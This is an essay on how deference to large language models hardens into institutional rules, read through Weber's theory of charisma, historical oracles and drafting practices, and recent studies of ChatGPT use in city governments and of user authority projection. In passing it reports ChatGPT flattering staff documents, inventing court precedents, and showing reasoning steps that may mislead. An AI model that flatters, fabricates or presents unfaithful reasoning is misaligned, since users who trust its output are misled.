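# How deference to a model's judgments becomes institutional rule and procedure

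## What are charismatic authority and routinization?

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, used the term charismatic authority for authority that rests on followers' belief in someone's exceptional powers or qualities. He held that such authority cannot last in its original form, and that if it survives, it changes into stable custom, rules or offices. He called this change routinization. Weber developed both ideas by studying prophets, war leaders, kings and priests. The same ideas can also describe how organizations ask a large language model what is fair, permitted or wise and then keep some of the answers as templates, policies and duties.

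In February 2025, for example, a resident of Bellingham, Washington, emailed the city's public works department to complain that plows had not cleared the snow from her street. An employee pasted the email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns and told her that crews had been out. The city sent the result with four words added. Sanford (2025) found in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that staff handled emails about parking, traffic and a homeless camp in the same way.

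Over more than a year, another employee, in the city's IT department, asked ChatGPT about AI policy and at one point requested an example policy for a city government. Seven of the ten guiding principles in Bellingham's draft policy appear to come partly from ChatGPT's answers, mainly with "AI system" changed to "solution". Nobody turned the snowplow reply itself into a rule, and the policy was still a draft in August 2025. If adopted, the principles would govern uses of AI like the snowplow reply, in which an employee asked a model how to answer a complaint.

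### Some working terms

In this report, *model* means a large language model that someone consults for advice, drafts or judgments, and *score* means an older statistical tool, such as a formula that rates a borrower's credit.

*Deference* is adopting a judgment because of its source, without settling the question for oneself. Copied text alone does not prove deference. Bellingham's IT director told Sanford that staff had vetted ChatGPT's output and gone back and forth a lot in drafting. If staff weighed each principle and agreed with it, they borrowed ChatGPT's wording without deferring to its judgment. The snowplow reply is harder to classify because the employee had already decided on the substance (crews had been out) but left the tone and the amount of regret to ChatGPT. The resident found the tone dismissive.

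*Model character* means the stable values, manner and habits of judgment that training gives a model. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) gives an example of manner. When city staff asked ChatGPT for feedback on reports and policies, it described them as "excellent", "well-crafted" and "highly professional". Praise that recurs across documents probably reflects the model more than the documents.

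*Institutionalization* is the process by which people come to follow a practice routinely, regardless of who began it. Even early on, they may not know where it came from. In early 2026 the council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, voted 3-0 for an ordinance on data centers. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) shows from the city manager's chat history that ChatGPT wrote most of the text. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together. A builder or an inspector could follow such a rule for years without learning where its wording came from.

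### Three grounds for obeying

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines authority more narrowly than everyday usage does. He distinguishes power, the chance of getting one's way despite resistance, from authority, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. To obey is to act on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has power over them, but it has authority only if it can issue orders and expect the smaller banks to follow them.

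Habit, affection and self-interest all lead people to obey. Weber thought that these motives, even together, were too weak a foundation for a system of command, and that people normally also believe the authority is legitimate. He sorted authority into three types according to why people hold that belief.

Legal-rational authority rests on belief in enacted rules and in the offices those rules create. People obey an impersonal system of rules, and they obey an official only on matters the rules assign to the office. Officials are technically trained and salaried, answer to a superior, do not own their posts, and put their decisions in writing.

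Traditional authority rests on belief in the sanctity of long-standing custom. People owe obedience to a person, the chief, who holds the position by custom and is bound by it. In the pure type, nobody can legislate, so new rules have to be presented as old ones only now recognized. Where custom sets no rule, the chief may grant or refuse favors at will. People who resist oppose the chief for breaking custom, not the system itself.

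Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person's exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character, and to the order that person reveals or lays down.

Suppose two neighbors quarrel over a field. An official checks that the office has jurisdiction, applies the statute and writes a decision that the loser can appeal. A traditional chief follows the way such quarrels have always been settled, and uses personal discretion if no custom applies. A prophet gives a judgment that is binding because it came from the prophet.

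In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the English translation, draws the main distinction between charismatic authority and the other two types, legal-rational and traditional. Those two both suit a settled and permanent society, while the charismatic leader sets out to oppose some established part of it.

### What marks charisma

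Weber took the word "charisma", which means "gift of grace", from the vocabulary of early Christianity. He used it for a quality that leads people to treat someone as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The definition doesn't depend on whether the person really has those powers. Weber includes Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler, and he puts shamans and berserk warriors on the same level as the most admired prophets and saviors. The quality doesn't have to look magical either, since he also names people with a reputation for healing or legal wisdom among those who receive this kind of deference.

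Recognition by the followers is therefore decisive. They give it freely, out of enthusiasm or out of despair and hope, and a sign or proof, originally a miracle, secures it. An outside observer would say the leader has authority because people believe, but members of the movement hold that people ought to believe because the leader has a genuine mission. Leaders treat recognition as a duty and anyone who withholds it as delinquent. Weber remarks that no prophet ever regarded his gift as depending on what the masses thought of him.

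Charismatic leaders must also keep proving themselves. A leader who goes a long time without success, and above all one whose leadership stops benefiting the followers, will probably lose authority. Weber's most striking example is the Chinese emperor. Defeat in war, drought, flood or unlucky signs in the sky could force him to do public penance or even abdicate, because his subjects took such events to show that he lacked the virtue of a true Son of Heaven. They therefore judged him partly on events that no ruler could control.

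Charismatic authority has no statutes, abstract legal principles or body of precedent, so the leader makes each judgment anew. Followers originally took each judgment for a revelation. Weber sums up the attitude with a formula from the Gospels: "It is written …, but I say unto you …". Earlier rulings do not bind later ones, so a follower with a new problem cannot work out the answer from them and has to ask the leader again. When two people who both claim charisma disagree, no higher norm can decide between them, and they can settle the dispute only by a contest, either through magic or actual fighting.

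The leader's disciples and henchmen come because the leader calls them. Unlike officials, they have no appointment, career, salary or fixed remit, and they live on gifts or booty.

### Why charisma does not stay pure

Nearly all of these features make charisma hard to keep. Followers are tied to the leader personally, so those ties are at risk whenever the leader is. The leader's judgments follow no rule, so nobody else can reliably supply them. The income is irregular, and only a small group of enthusiasts will live that way for long; most disciples eventually have to make a living from their calling. A large following needs everyday administration, and gifts and plunder cannot pay for it year after year. A group that wants to become a lasting community therefore has to give up some of what made its authority charismatic. This is why Weber writes that pure charismatic authority exists "only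 in the process of originating".

Swatos's short encyclopedia entry, *Routinization*, emphasizes the leader's disappearance, which charismatic authority cannot directly survive. The pressure to routinize is most visible then, and Weber lists six ways in which groups settle the succession. But Weber's own account is broader: he calls the change from a band of disciples to a staff fit for everyday conditions the most fundamental problem, and he says that routinization continues after a successor is in place. Swatos also attributes to Weber the view that all legitimate authority is rooted in charisma, which is hard to reconcile with Weber's treatment of enacted rules and tradition as independent grounds of legitimacy.

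The interests of ordinary followers and of the leader's staff drive the change. Followers want the community to continue because they believe in it and gain from it. The staff want this more strongly, and also want to secure their own position. Discipleship cuts people off from family life and ordinary work, but a disciple who becomes a priest with a regular income, or a companion in arms who receives land, gains a livelihood while keeping a share in the mission. So the staff have reason to reserve posts, fix revenues and set tests for newcomers, and each of these steps replaces the leader's call with a rule. Weber observes that a genuine charismatic leader can oppose such entry requirements, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot.

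The disciples' self-interest only partly explains routinization. Administration also needs some settled order to function. Weber adds that the people subject to it need traditions of practice and judicial decision just as the staff do. Someone who brings a grievance wants to know roughly how such grievances are usually resolved.

Charisma can be routinized into tradition, enacted rules, or a combination of the two, depending on whether anyone deliberately legislates. It becomes traditional when, for instance, a family comes to hold the leader's standing by birth. Weber's classic case is caste in India, where in his account even the village barber, laundryman and watchman held their positions through inherited charisma. Charisma becomes legal when someone enacts norms that define a post and its powers. Weber found that this produced a bureaucratic office of the modern kind mainly in the ancient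 Mediterranean and the modern West. Elsewhere, he thought, a mission much more commonly turned into a post within a ruler's personal following.

Routinization usually involves conflict. People remember the original leader, and for some time personal claims to charisma compete with claims that rest on birth or position.

### Charisma of office

Part of the original belief can survive the change by moving from the person to the position. Charisma of office is exceptional authority that belongs to a position and passes to whoever holds it. Weber's main example is the ordination of priests, in which a church transmits a power through anointing, consecration or the laying on of hands. Because this power does not depend on the recipient's own gifts, believers ask whether a priest went through the proper rite instead of having to judge whether he is holy. Ordination leaves an indelible mark, and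 Swatos notes that the office lends sanctity to what its holder does, generally regardless of his moral character.

The power to absolve people of mortal sins went through this change. At first it belonged only to martyrs and ascetics, whose lives had proved their holiness. Later it belonged to the office of bishop or priest. This made absolution more convenient, since a parish priest is easier to find than a saint and nobody has to judge whether the saint is real. But it also meant that a bad priest could absolve as effectively as a good one. Many Christians refused to accept this, and Weber traces the dispute from the Montanist and Donatist movements of the early church to the Puritan revolution. The Quakers called a preacher whose authority came only from his office a "hireling".

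An ordinary bureaucratic post also gives authority to whoever fills it, but nobody has to believe that the holder, such as a tax inspector, has exceptional powers. The inspector's authority comes from the rule that created the post and ends where the rule ends. A priest's authority, by contrast, depends on the belief that ordination gives the priest something other people lack.

### Pure types and mixed cases

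These concepts are ideal types. Weber sharpened each one to isolate a single basis of obedience, and he expected real cases to rarely match one exactly. The Catholic Church, by his account, ordains priests into a charisma of office and also runs a large bureaucracy. Cabinet government combines bureaucratic and charismatic components. Even a thoroughly bureaucratic organization is headed by someone who did not get there by ordinary bureaucratic appointment.

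Weber did not count this as an objection. He explicitly denied that his scheme could cover all of historical reality, and clear concepts let a historian say which parts of a mixed arrangement come close to which type. It is therefore usually more informative to ask about an authority's features one at a time than to call the whole authority "charismatic" or "legal": what people believe about it, whether it must keep proving itself, whether its past judgments are binding, and whether its standing would pass to a successor. These features may well fit different types.

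## How did earlier institutions turn consultation into procedure?

A group can replace a charismatic leader by consulting an oracle or drawing lots and accepting the result. Weber observed that the new leader's legitimacy then depends on the legitimacy of the technique, and called this a form of legalization. As with ordination, followers check the procedure instead of judging the person.

Earlier institutions also turned consultation into procedure. Greek cities sent envoys to Delphi, the Azande of Central Africa gave poison to fowls as an oracle, early courts asked gods to settle lawsuits, and Ming emperors had secretaries draft their replies. In each case we can ask who could consult, who framed the question, who interpreted the answer, what people recorded, and what they did when the answer proved wrong.

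### Greek cities at Delphi

The oracle at Delphi was a priestess, the Pythia, and Greeks believed that the god Apollo spoke through her. She held the post for life. The writer Plutarch, a priest at Delphi in the first century AD, described the Pythia of his day as a woman from a poor peasant home with no special knowledge or talent. Her authority resembled charisma of office in that it did not depend on her own gifts.

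The priestess at Delphi answered questions on one day a month and not at all in winter. Scott (2014), in *Delphi*, counts nine days a year, and Bowden (2020), in *Athens and Delphi in the Classical Period*, counts eight. Delphians went first, then Greeks whose communities belonged to the sanctuary's governing council, then other Greeks, then everyone else. Delphi could also let favored cities and individuals go to the front of their group. In Attalus' *Delphi Honours the Hieromnemones*, a translated decree of 269/8 BC, the city grants this priority to council delegates and their descendants. Visitors needed a Delphian to accompany them, and they paid a fee. Under an agreement of 402 BC, the city of Phaselis paid seven drachmas and two obols for an official question, and a private citizen of Phaselis paid four obols, about two days' pay for an Athenian juryman.

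The askers framed the question, and they rarely asked what would happen. They usually asked "would it be better and more profitable for us to do X?" or "to which gods should we pray before we do it?" Athens took unusual care over the framing in 352/1 BC, when its assembly had to decide whether to lease out some sacred land or leave it untilled. Officials wrote the two options on matching pieces of tin and sealed one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar. Three envoys, one of them from the city's Council, then went to Delphi to ask Apollo which jar the Athenians should follow, so nobody there could have known which answer favored which option.

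Scott finds no ancient source that settles whether the priests merely wrote down the Pythia's words or also interpreted them, put them into verse or made them up. The familiar picture of a raving woman whose babble the priests had to translate comes mostly from late Roman writers, several of them hostile to pagan religion. The envoys carried the answer home, where their fellow citizens went on arguing about what to do with it. Scott thinks much of the oracle's value was that this process slowed a divided community down and then pushed it toward agreement. This is weaker than deference, since the citizens still had to settle the question themselves.

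Some oracles' answers stayed in use long after the debates that prompted them. Athens kept an archive of oracles, and the orator Demosthenes cited Delphic responses from it as general moral guidance. *State and Religion in Athenian Inscriptions* describes an Athenian decree, no later than about 435 BC, that required offerings of barley and wheat to the sanctuary at Eleusis "in accordance with tradition and the oracle from Delphi". The decree also fixed what share of the harvest people owed and how officials were to collect it. The oracle justified the duty, but as far as the text shows, the administrative details came from the specially appointed drafting board that proposed the decree.

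The Athenians seem to have consulted Delphi rarely. Bowden counts only 28 known consultations up to 300 BC, and the Athenians had other ways of learning what the gods wanted.

It was very hard to catch the oracle in a mistake. A city that chose X over Y on the oracle's advice, and suffered for it, never found out how Y would have gone. In the most famous failure, Croesus, king of Lydia, asked a more direct question, whether to make war on Persia, and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Herodotus blames Croesus for misreading the answer. Stories like this are poor evidence of how often Delphi was right, because ancient authors retold them to make a point. Bowden notes that in Greek literature the Delphic responses always turn out to be correct.

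### The Azande poison oracle

The Azande, who live around the watershed between the Nile and Uele rivers, consulted an oracle by giving poison to chickens. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who spent twenty months with them, published the classic account in 1937 as *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic Among the Azande*. An operator gave a fowl *benge*, a strychnine-like poison from the root of a creeper, and a questioner told the poison to kill or spare the bird depending on whether something was true. A photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows a boy as the operator. Azande normally repeated the test on a second fowl with the terms reversed, so a valid verdict required one bird to die and the other to live.

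Zeitlyn, in *Spiders In and Out of Court*, stresses that yes-or-no answers limited what an operator could read into the result. Most of the human judgment went into the question instead. Azande believed that witchcraft lay behind most misfortunes, and they used the oracle to find the witch, but it could only confirm or clear a suspect whom the asker already had in mind. Evans-Pritchard (1935) explains in *Witchcraft* that askers named people with whom they were on bad terms. A quarrelsome neighbor therefore came up often and acquired a reputation as a witch, while nobles, and to a lesser degree rich commoners, were immune from accusation.

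A Zande could refer a verdict upward, first to a superior's oracle and finally to the king's. The king's oracle used the same poison in the same way, but its verdict was final because it was the king's. When someone died, the family had to get the name of the witch responsible from a chief's oracle before it could take revenge. Evans-Pritchard concluded that the chiefs' power rested to a great extent on their control of the oracles.

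The Azande kept no written record that would have let people compare verdicts, and the verdicts did conflict. One family might learn that witchcraft had killed a kinsman, while another learned that the same man was the witch responsible for a death in their own family and that their vengeance magic had killed him. Zeitlyn notes that only the king and the princes who governed provinces heard both versions, and that they did not discuss them.

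When an oracle got something wrong, Azande noticed, and they explained the error by saying that someone had gathered the wrong kind of poison, the operator had broken a taboo, or a witch had interfered with the test. Each explanation was reasonable to anyone who accepted the others, and each let people fault a particular consultation without doubting the practice. Evans-Pritchard considered these beliefs logical but mistaken. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Winch objected to calling them mistaken. According to Overing's *Introduction*, Winch held that people's sense of what is real is itself built from the conventions of their society. His objection matters less for the history than for what counts as a wrong verdict. Azande had their own tests for that, and nearly all of them were tests of procedure.

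Believing in divination did not always protect people who consulted diviners. Zeitlyn reports that under an old law among the Bamoun of Cameroon, anyone who consulted a diviner about an important man's illness and affirmed that he would live was killed if the man died.

### From oracles to jurists

Weber's sociology of law, part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, traces how trained lawyers came to do work that oracles had once done. In the oldest procedure he describes, the parties to a dispute questioned a god or a magical power through an oracle or an ordeal. They had to use exactly the right words, and one slip could lose the case, because people thought a badly put question could not bring a true answer. Weber called such procedure formal but irrational because strict rules governed how the question was put, but the answer came without reasons that anyone could follow.

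New rules came from law prophets, who announced the law as a revelation and whom the community credited with a special gift for knowing it. In early Germanic assemblies, a judgment needed the free men's assent, and a man who disagreed could challenge it by proposing a different one. The lawspeaker of medieval Scandinavia was more like an official. The assembly elected him, and he had to recite the law in public at regular intervals, which let listeners notice if it had changed.

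In Rome, priests called pontiffs at first controlled the formulas that a lawsuit required. Later, private jurists answered legal questions, and Weber compares their early opinions to oracles because they too came without reasons. Then opinions accumulated, pupils studied them, and jurists began to argue from one case to the next. Weber's sequence ends with lawyers who have a systematic education and apply general rules. Once judges gave reasons for their decisions, losers could dispute those reasons, whereas someone who lost before an oracle could complain only that the ritual had gone wrong.

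Weber did not think that every society went through these stages in this order. He also gave great weight to how lawyers learned their trade. English lawyers, who learned through practice in a guild, built a different kind of law from that of university-trained jurists on the European continent.

Older and newer forms of consultation can also operate side by side. In the 1980s, when Zeitlyn did fieldwork among the Mambila of Cameroon, diviners detected witches by reading how a spider or a crab had disturbed a set of leaf cards. Witchcraft was a crime under the national penal code, and the diviners testified for the prosecution in state courts. Convictions brought between six months and ten years in prison.

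### Draft replies for the Ming emperor

In Ming China (1368–1644), the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, which left the throne with far more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries in the Grand Secretariat later began to read the memorials that officials sent in and attach a slip with a proposed reply to each, a practice called *piaoni*, or draft replying. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write something else.

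Each memorial an official sent reached the emperor with a secretary's draft response, so nobody had to decide to consult. The draft was already worded as an order, so it needed no interpreter, and once approved it went out as the emperor's own words. Palace eunuchs often did the red-ink writing for him, so a secretary who wanted his drafts approved had to get along with them. Secretaries were also vulnerable to the emperor. Zhang Juzheng dominated the government as senior grand secretary from 1572 to 1582, but after his death the emperor stripped him of his honors and confiscated his family's property.

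Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that organizations that draft with models are repeating this history. Niu claims that the capacity to process information can shift to whoever prepares the documents, even while the right to decide stays where it was. This can happen because approving a fluent draft takes a moment, while rejecting it means going back to the records, working out the problem again and writing a new reply. A busy ruler or official will therefore usually approve. Niu adds that an employee who overrides the system and errs bears the full blame, while one who follows it can point to its reliability.

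The argument about effort is plausible and doesn't require the drafter to want power, but the evidence is weaker. Niu relies largely on research into older kinds of automation to show that people tend to accept drafts. The main example with a model is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu treats it as a structural failure rather than one lawyer's lapse. But a brief is only a request for a judge's decision. The person who signed this one didn't catch the invented cases, but court procedure gave the opposing lawyers a reason to check them. They could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible.

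Niu also finds that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for growth in their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these governments absorb failures out of public view, but they may simply have fewer of them. The comparison also has no data on whether people accepted or rejected drafts.

The Ming parallel is inexact in several ways. Emperors could leave a memorial unanswered instead of approving or rejecting a draft, and the Wanli Emperor did so for years. Niu's statement that the draft effectively became the decision is too strong for a ruler like him. Grand secretaries had careers, allies and enemies, so an emperor had to consider how a draft might benefit its author. A model has no career, though the company that trains it or the employee who writes the prompt may well have an interest in the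 result. An emperor could also punish a secretary, whereas nobody can punish a model in a way that would make its next draft more careful.

The most important difference is how much effort it takes to reject a draft. The emperor got only one, while a person using a model can ask for five, or for the best case against the first, in under a minute. That removes much of the work of writing an alternative, which is half of Niu's mechanism. The person still has to find out which draft is accurate, and having five fluent drafts instead of one may not make that easier.

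### Where the power went

When consultation led to a bad outcome, people usually blamed something other than the practice of asking, such as Croesus's reading of the oracle, spoiled poison, a misspoken formula, or a disgraced secretary. They had a regular way to say that an answer was wrong in substance only with the later jurists, who gave reasons for their judgments.

The cases differ more in who gained. The Pythia got a house and a post for life, and Delphi earned fees and could grant privileges. The cities that consulted her still chose the question and made the final decision. Among the Azande, the chiefs gained because they owned the oracles that counted, while the boy who administered the poison gained nothing. In Weber's history of law, power moved to the interpreters, who alone could say what an old ruling meant for a new dispute. In Ming China, it moved to the drafters and to the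 eunuchs who handled the red ink.

These outcomes seem to depend on how much work remained between the answer and the action. When the answer was only a yes or a no, or a choice between two jars, influence lay with whoever set the question or controlled access. When a ruling had to cover new cases, influence lay with people who had training. When the answer was a finished text, almost nothing remained except to approve it, so influence lay with whoever had written it. Four cases from such different societies can suggest this pattern but not establish it. People ask models for all three kinds of answer. The snowplow reply in Bellingham was finished text, so it resembles the Ming slips more than the Pythia's answers.

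## Why do people defer to a model, and is that charisma?

The Bellingham employee who sent ChatGPT's reply about the snowplows may have thought the model was a better judge of tone, or may just have wanted to get through the inbox. Either motive would lead to the same email, but only the first is deference. The difference also matters in Weber's account, where self-interest alone does not sustain authority.

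People may defer to a model because they see something like charisma in it, or because its answers seem objective, like the result of a calculation. Employees may also defer because their organization's rules require them to follow the model's answers, whatever they think of it. Researchers have rarely, if ever, tested these explanations against one another. Most of the evidence comes from individual users in experiments and chat logs, and some of it concerns older algorithms.

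### The case for charisma

In *Charismatic machines*, the sociologist Barisione (2026) argues that generative AI systems have epistemic power, which he defines as the capacity to shape what people collectively find credible and to confer legitimacy on knowledge. He draws on Weber and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In his account, users misperceive these systems as both human-like, because they convincingly perform understanding, and superhuman, because they are not human.

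The combination of superhuman ability and conversation matters more than either one alone. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but people don't ask it whether to forgive a tenant's late rent. A colleague can discuss the question but may have a grudge against the tenant or remember the last case poorly. It is natural to take the question to a model that seems to converse like a colleague without having a colleague's limits.

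Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, arrive at a similar combination from psychology. They argue that human-likeness makes it conceivable to hand a judgment over to a machine but gives nobody a reason to do so. Humans can think, but there are many we would not ask to calculate a drug dose. On this account, people defer when they also credit the machine with superior expertise, accuracy or information. Lack and colleagues think models benefit from people's old habit of assuming that machines are precise and objective, while also sounding as if they understand.

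Barisione expects this kind of authority to be unstable, because people who credit a model with special insight will also blame it when they suspect manipulation, bias or deception. He thinks interfaces, infrastructure, other users and the social setting also contribute to the authority, because they affect what people attribute to the model.

The theory's main advantage is that it can explain why people ask models about right and wrong as well as about facts. It also explains how admiration for a model can quickly turn into anger.

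### The case for apparent objectivity

*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) proposes adding a fourth type, rational-technical authority, to Weber's three. Its legitimacy comes from statistical optimization and claims of objectivity. People would then accept a model's answer for roughly the same reason they accept an official's, because it seems to come from an impersonal procedure that treats everyone the same way.

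Lustig's *Algorithmic Authority*, written around 2014, makes a related argument about Bitcoin, based on interviews with users and a survey of them. Many of them preferred an algorithm to banks and governments, which they considered untrustworthy, but they thought human judgment still had to mediate what the code did. Lustig concluded that the authority of algorithms draws most heavily on legal-rational ideals, and that an algorithm has to look objective to gain legitimacy this way. Lustig also noticed religious language about Bitcoin's unknown creator, and suggested that the currency had some charismatic authority by proxy.

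Under this theory, people can defer to a model without admiring it. A manager who finds ChatGPT dull may still prefer its ranking of grant applications to a committee's, because the committee's members have friends among the applicants.

"Legal-rational" may not be the right name for what the manager believes. Legal-rational authority rests on enacted rules. Bitcoin comes fairly close to that, since its code is public and its users constantly argue about it. But nobody in Bellingham can look up the rule that determined how much regret ChatGPT expressed about a snowy street. The model has no jurisdiction and no superior a resident could appeal to. People's belief in the model seems closer to a belief in expertise. Patients follow a doctor's advice because they think the doctor knows more than they do, even though no statute obliges them to.

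Torkestani and Mansouri also describe a gap between how much people rely on AI systems and how little they say they trust them. This gap fits poorly with a theory of charisma, since devotion should come with trust, and with their own theory, since people who believed the answers were objective would presumably trust the systems. It seems more likely that people rely on systems they don't trust because doing so is convenient or because they have to.

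### The case for the organization's rules

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review research on how people and machines work together and distinguish several things that the word "authority" tends to blur. Trust is what people expect of a system's competence and reliability. Reliance is whether and how they use its output. Authority is the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organization attaches to that output. Legitimacy is whether people regard that arrangement as appropriate. One employee may have to follow a system she distrusts, while another may trust a system's advice but deny that it has any right to direct his work.

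Yasseri and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a system that recommends who should do which task. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the same recommendation becomes the default assignment, and employees have to justify any override. The software is identical, but it has far more influence in the second workplace because the requirement to justify overrides gives its output authority. Yasseri and colleagues add that the system still does not hold authority as a human office-holder does, and that the people who set up and oversee the arrangement remain responsible.

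Weber's definition of authority requires a command that people obey. ChatGPT gave Bellingham's staff suggestions, which they did not have to send. By Weber's standard, the model had no authority over the employee, even if the employee admired its writing.

The theory explains less about how such rules begin. Somebody has to make a system's recommendations the default. A manager might do this because the recommendations are cheap, because they are easy to defend if something goes wrong, or because the manager thinks they are good. That last reason depends on what people believe about the model. So the theories of charisma and objectivity are partly about why people want a model's answer, while the theory of organizational rules is about why other people then have to follow it.

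### Does a model meet Weber's criteria?

Barisione's theory does best on the criterion Weber thought decisive, which is recognition by followers. Weber's definition did not depend on whether a leader really had exceptional powers, so it doesn't matter here whether a model really understands anything. Smith (2013), in *Charisma disenchanted*, takes this reading furthest, arguing that charisma is an idea a group shares about someone, and that leaders owe their charismatic standing more to followers' recognition than to any magnetism of their own. If Smith is right, a machine without magnetism could hold that status, provided that enough people conferred it.

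But in Weber's account, a charismatic leader's followers also think that recognizing the leader is a duty, and that anyone who withholds recognition is at fault. Someone who likes ChatGPT's advice on letters seldom thinks that colleagues who write their own are betraying a cause. An employer can require staff to use a model, but that duty comes from the job. Charismatic leaders' followers also form a community around them, whereas people mostly consult a model individually.

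Weber's requirement of an individual person with a mission is harder to apply to a model, which has no calling and doesn't ask for followers. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* describes charisma as an "absolutely personal" gift that inspires devotion to one leader, and connects it with the idea of a calling.

Barisione replies in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber* that the purely personal picture comes mainly from the late lectures and from the political scientists who relied on them. In much of *Economy and Society*, Weber also located charisma in institutions, in rituals of investiture and in types of role. Particular situations activated it, as when people turned to a magician during a drought or to a warlord during an enemy attack. If charisma can belong to a role, perhaps a machine that fills the role can have it.

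This reply helps less than it seems to. Barisione accepts that Weber thought charisma in its pure form was originally personal. A priest's office, for example, gets its exceptional standing from holy people who came before it. It is hard to say whose charisma a model would have inherited. Lustig's idea of charisma by proxy suggests that it could come from the founders of AI companies, some of whom have devoted admirers. But a city employee who asks a model for a polite reply about snow is probably not thinking about them.

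Another of Weber's criteria for charisma is that the leader breaks with what is already established. The content of a model's answers usually doesn't, though their form is a little like that of a prophet's judgments, since the model produces each answer afresh and isn't bound by earlier ones. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' outputs cluster around typical ideas, because training draws on the aggregate of human writing and later adjustments favor familiar responses. Someone who asks a model for an office policy, for example, will mostly get a good version of what other offices have already written.

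Weber also thought that charismatic leaders must keep proving themselves, and people do abandon machines that fail them. This fits Barisione's prediction of instability, but it also fits nearly any other explanation. Lack and colleagues give the example of a coffee maker that works on only half of the mornings when its owner has set it. The owner soon stops trusting it, though charisma plays no part. To support Barisione's theory in particular, one would need to find people who react to a model's mistakes as a kind of betrayal, and not just as evidence that it works badly.

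The clearest mismatch is economic. Weber thought that pure charisma was hostile to routine economic life. Barisione's own article on Weber quotes a passage that distinguishes the prophet by the fact that "his prophecy is unremunerated". Companies sell access to models by subscription, and offices buy it to get routine work done more cheaply. A defender of the theory could reply that charisma of office is compatible with salaries and fees, as in the case of a paid priest. That is true, but the defender would be conceding that models resemble charisma only after routinization, and would then have to explain how the routinized form appeared without pure charisma coming first.

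A model can meet Weber's criterion of perceived exceptional powers, but little else in his account of charisma fits it well. "Charismatic" reasonably describes how some users feel about models, but it is probably the wrong classification for the authority that models have in organizations.

### Users who treat a model as a master

The best evidence that anyone regards a model the way the followers Weber described regarded a prophet comes from chat logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and rate the conversations.

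One of the scales measured "authority projection", in which a user treats the model as a source of superior or definitive guidance. In a mild case, the user says something like "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly places the model's judgment above their own, and in a severe one, the user treats the model as a sovereign or divine authority and explicitly submits to it. In one cluster of conversations, users called the model "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions, and let it direct their daily routines, relationships and money. Some exchanges lasted more than a hundred turns.

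Severe cases of this kind were rare. They occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but much less often than severe signs of vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about one in 300. The researchers also rated whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of these, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments, in which a user systematically hands moral judgment to the model, was rarer, but also exceeded one in 10,000.

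The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Authority projection also had one of the strongest associations with signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message the model drafted. This is a correlation, and people in difficulty may be more likely both to submit to a model and to act in ways they regret.

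In a separate set of chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. These chats also became a larger share of the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why the share grew, and a change in who submits ratings could explain it.

The figures call for caution for two reasons. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's severity ratings fell within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale that allows many disagreements about whether a case is moderate or severe. Also, some users who call a model "Master" or "daddy" and ask it to "punish" them may be role-playing, without really believing in the model's authority.

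With those reservations, the severe cases are the strongest evidence for Barisione's view. These users express personal devotion and surrender, which neither the model's apparent objectivity nor an employer's rule explains well. But they are consumers talking about their own lives, and the study gives no reason to think that a procurement officer or a school principal consults a model in this spirit. The milder statement, "you're the expert on this", credits the model with expertise and is much closer to what one would expect in an office.

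Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from the harm they are measuring. A patient can reasonably defer to a doctor, and whether deferring to a model distorts someone's judgment depends on what follows from it.

### Visible reasoning and written reasons

Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, a technique called chain of thought that tends to improve the answers. Users may see those steps, a summary of them, or just a label such as "evaluating". The visible steps do not always match the process that produced the answer, and Lack and colleagues argue that these steps can mislead people by resembling a careful expert's deliberation.

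Their paper is a conceptual argument with no participants of its own. They explicitly do not claim that visible reasoning always increases deference. In their account, deference comes from the human-like cues that visible reasoning supplies, combined with a belief that the machine is superior. They still think the risk is serious enough to justify discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

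The most telling evidence they cite is from medicine and concerns AI tools that predate today's models. Clinicians in one study saw AI outputs with explanations, some of which contradicted known medical facts. Some clinicians concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This is a very pure form of deference, since they had grounds to reject the advice but doubted themselves instead. The study supports the claim that perceived superiority drives deference. It is consistent with both Barisione's view and his rivals', because it does not show whether the clinicians attributed superhuman insight or superior calculation to the model.

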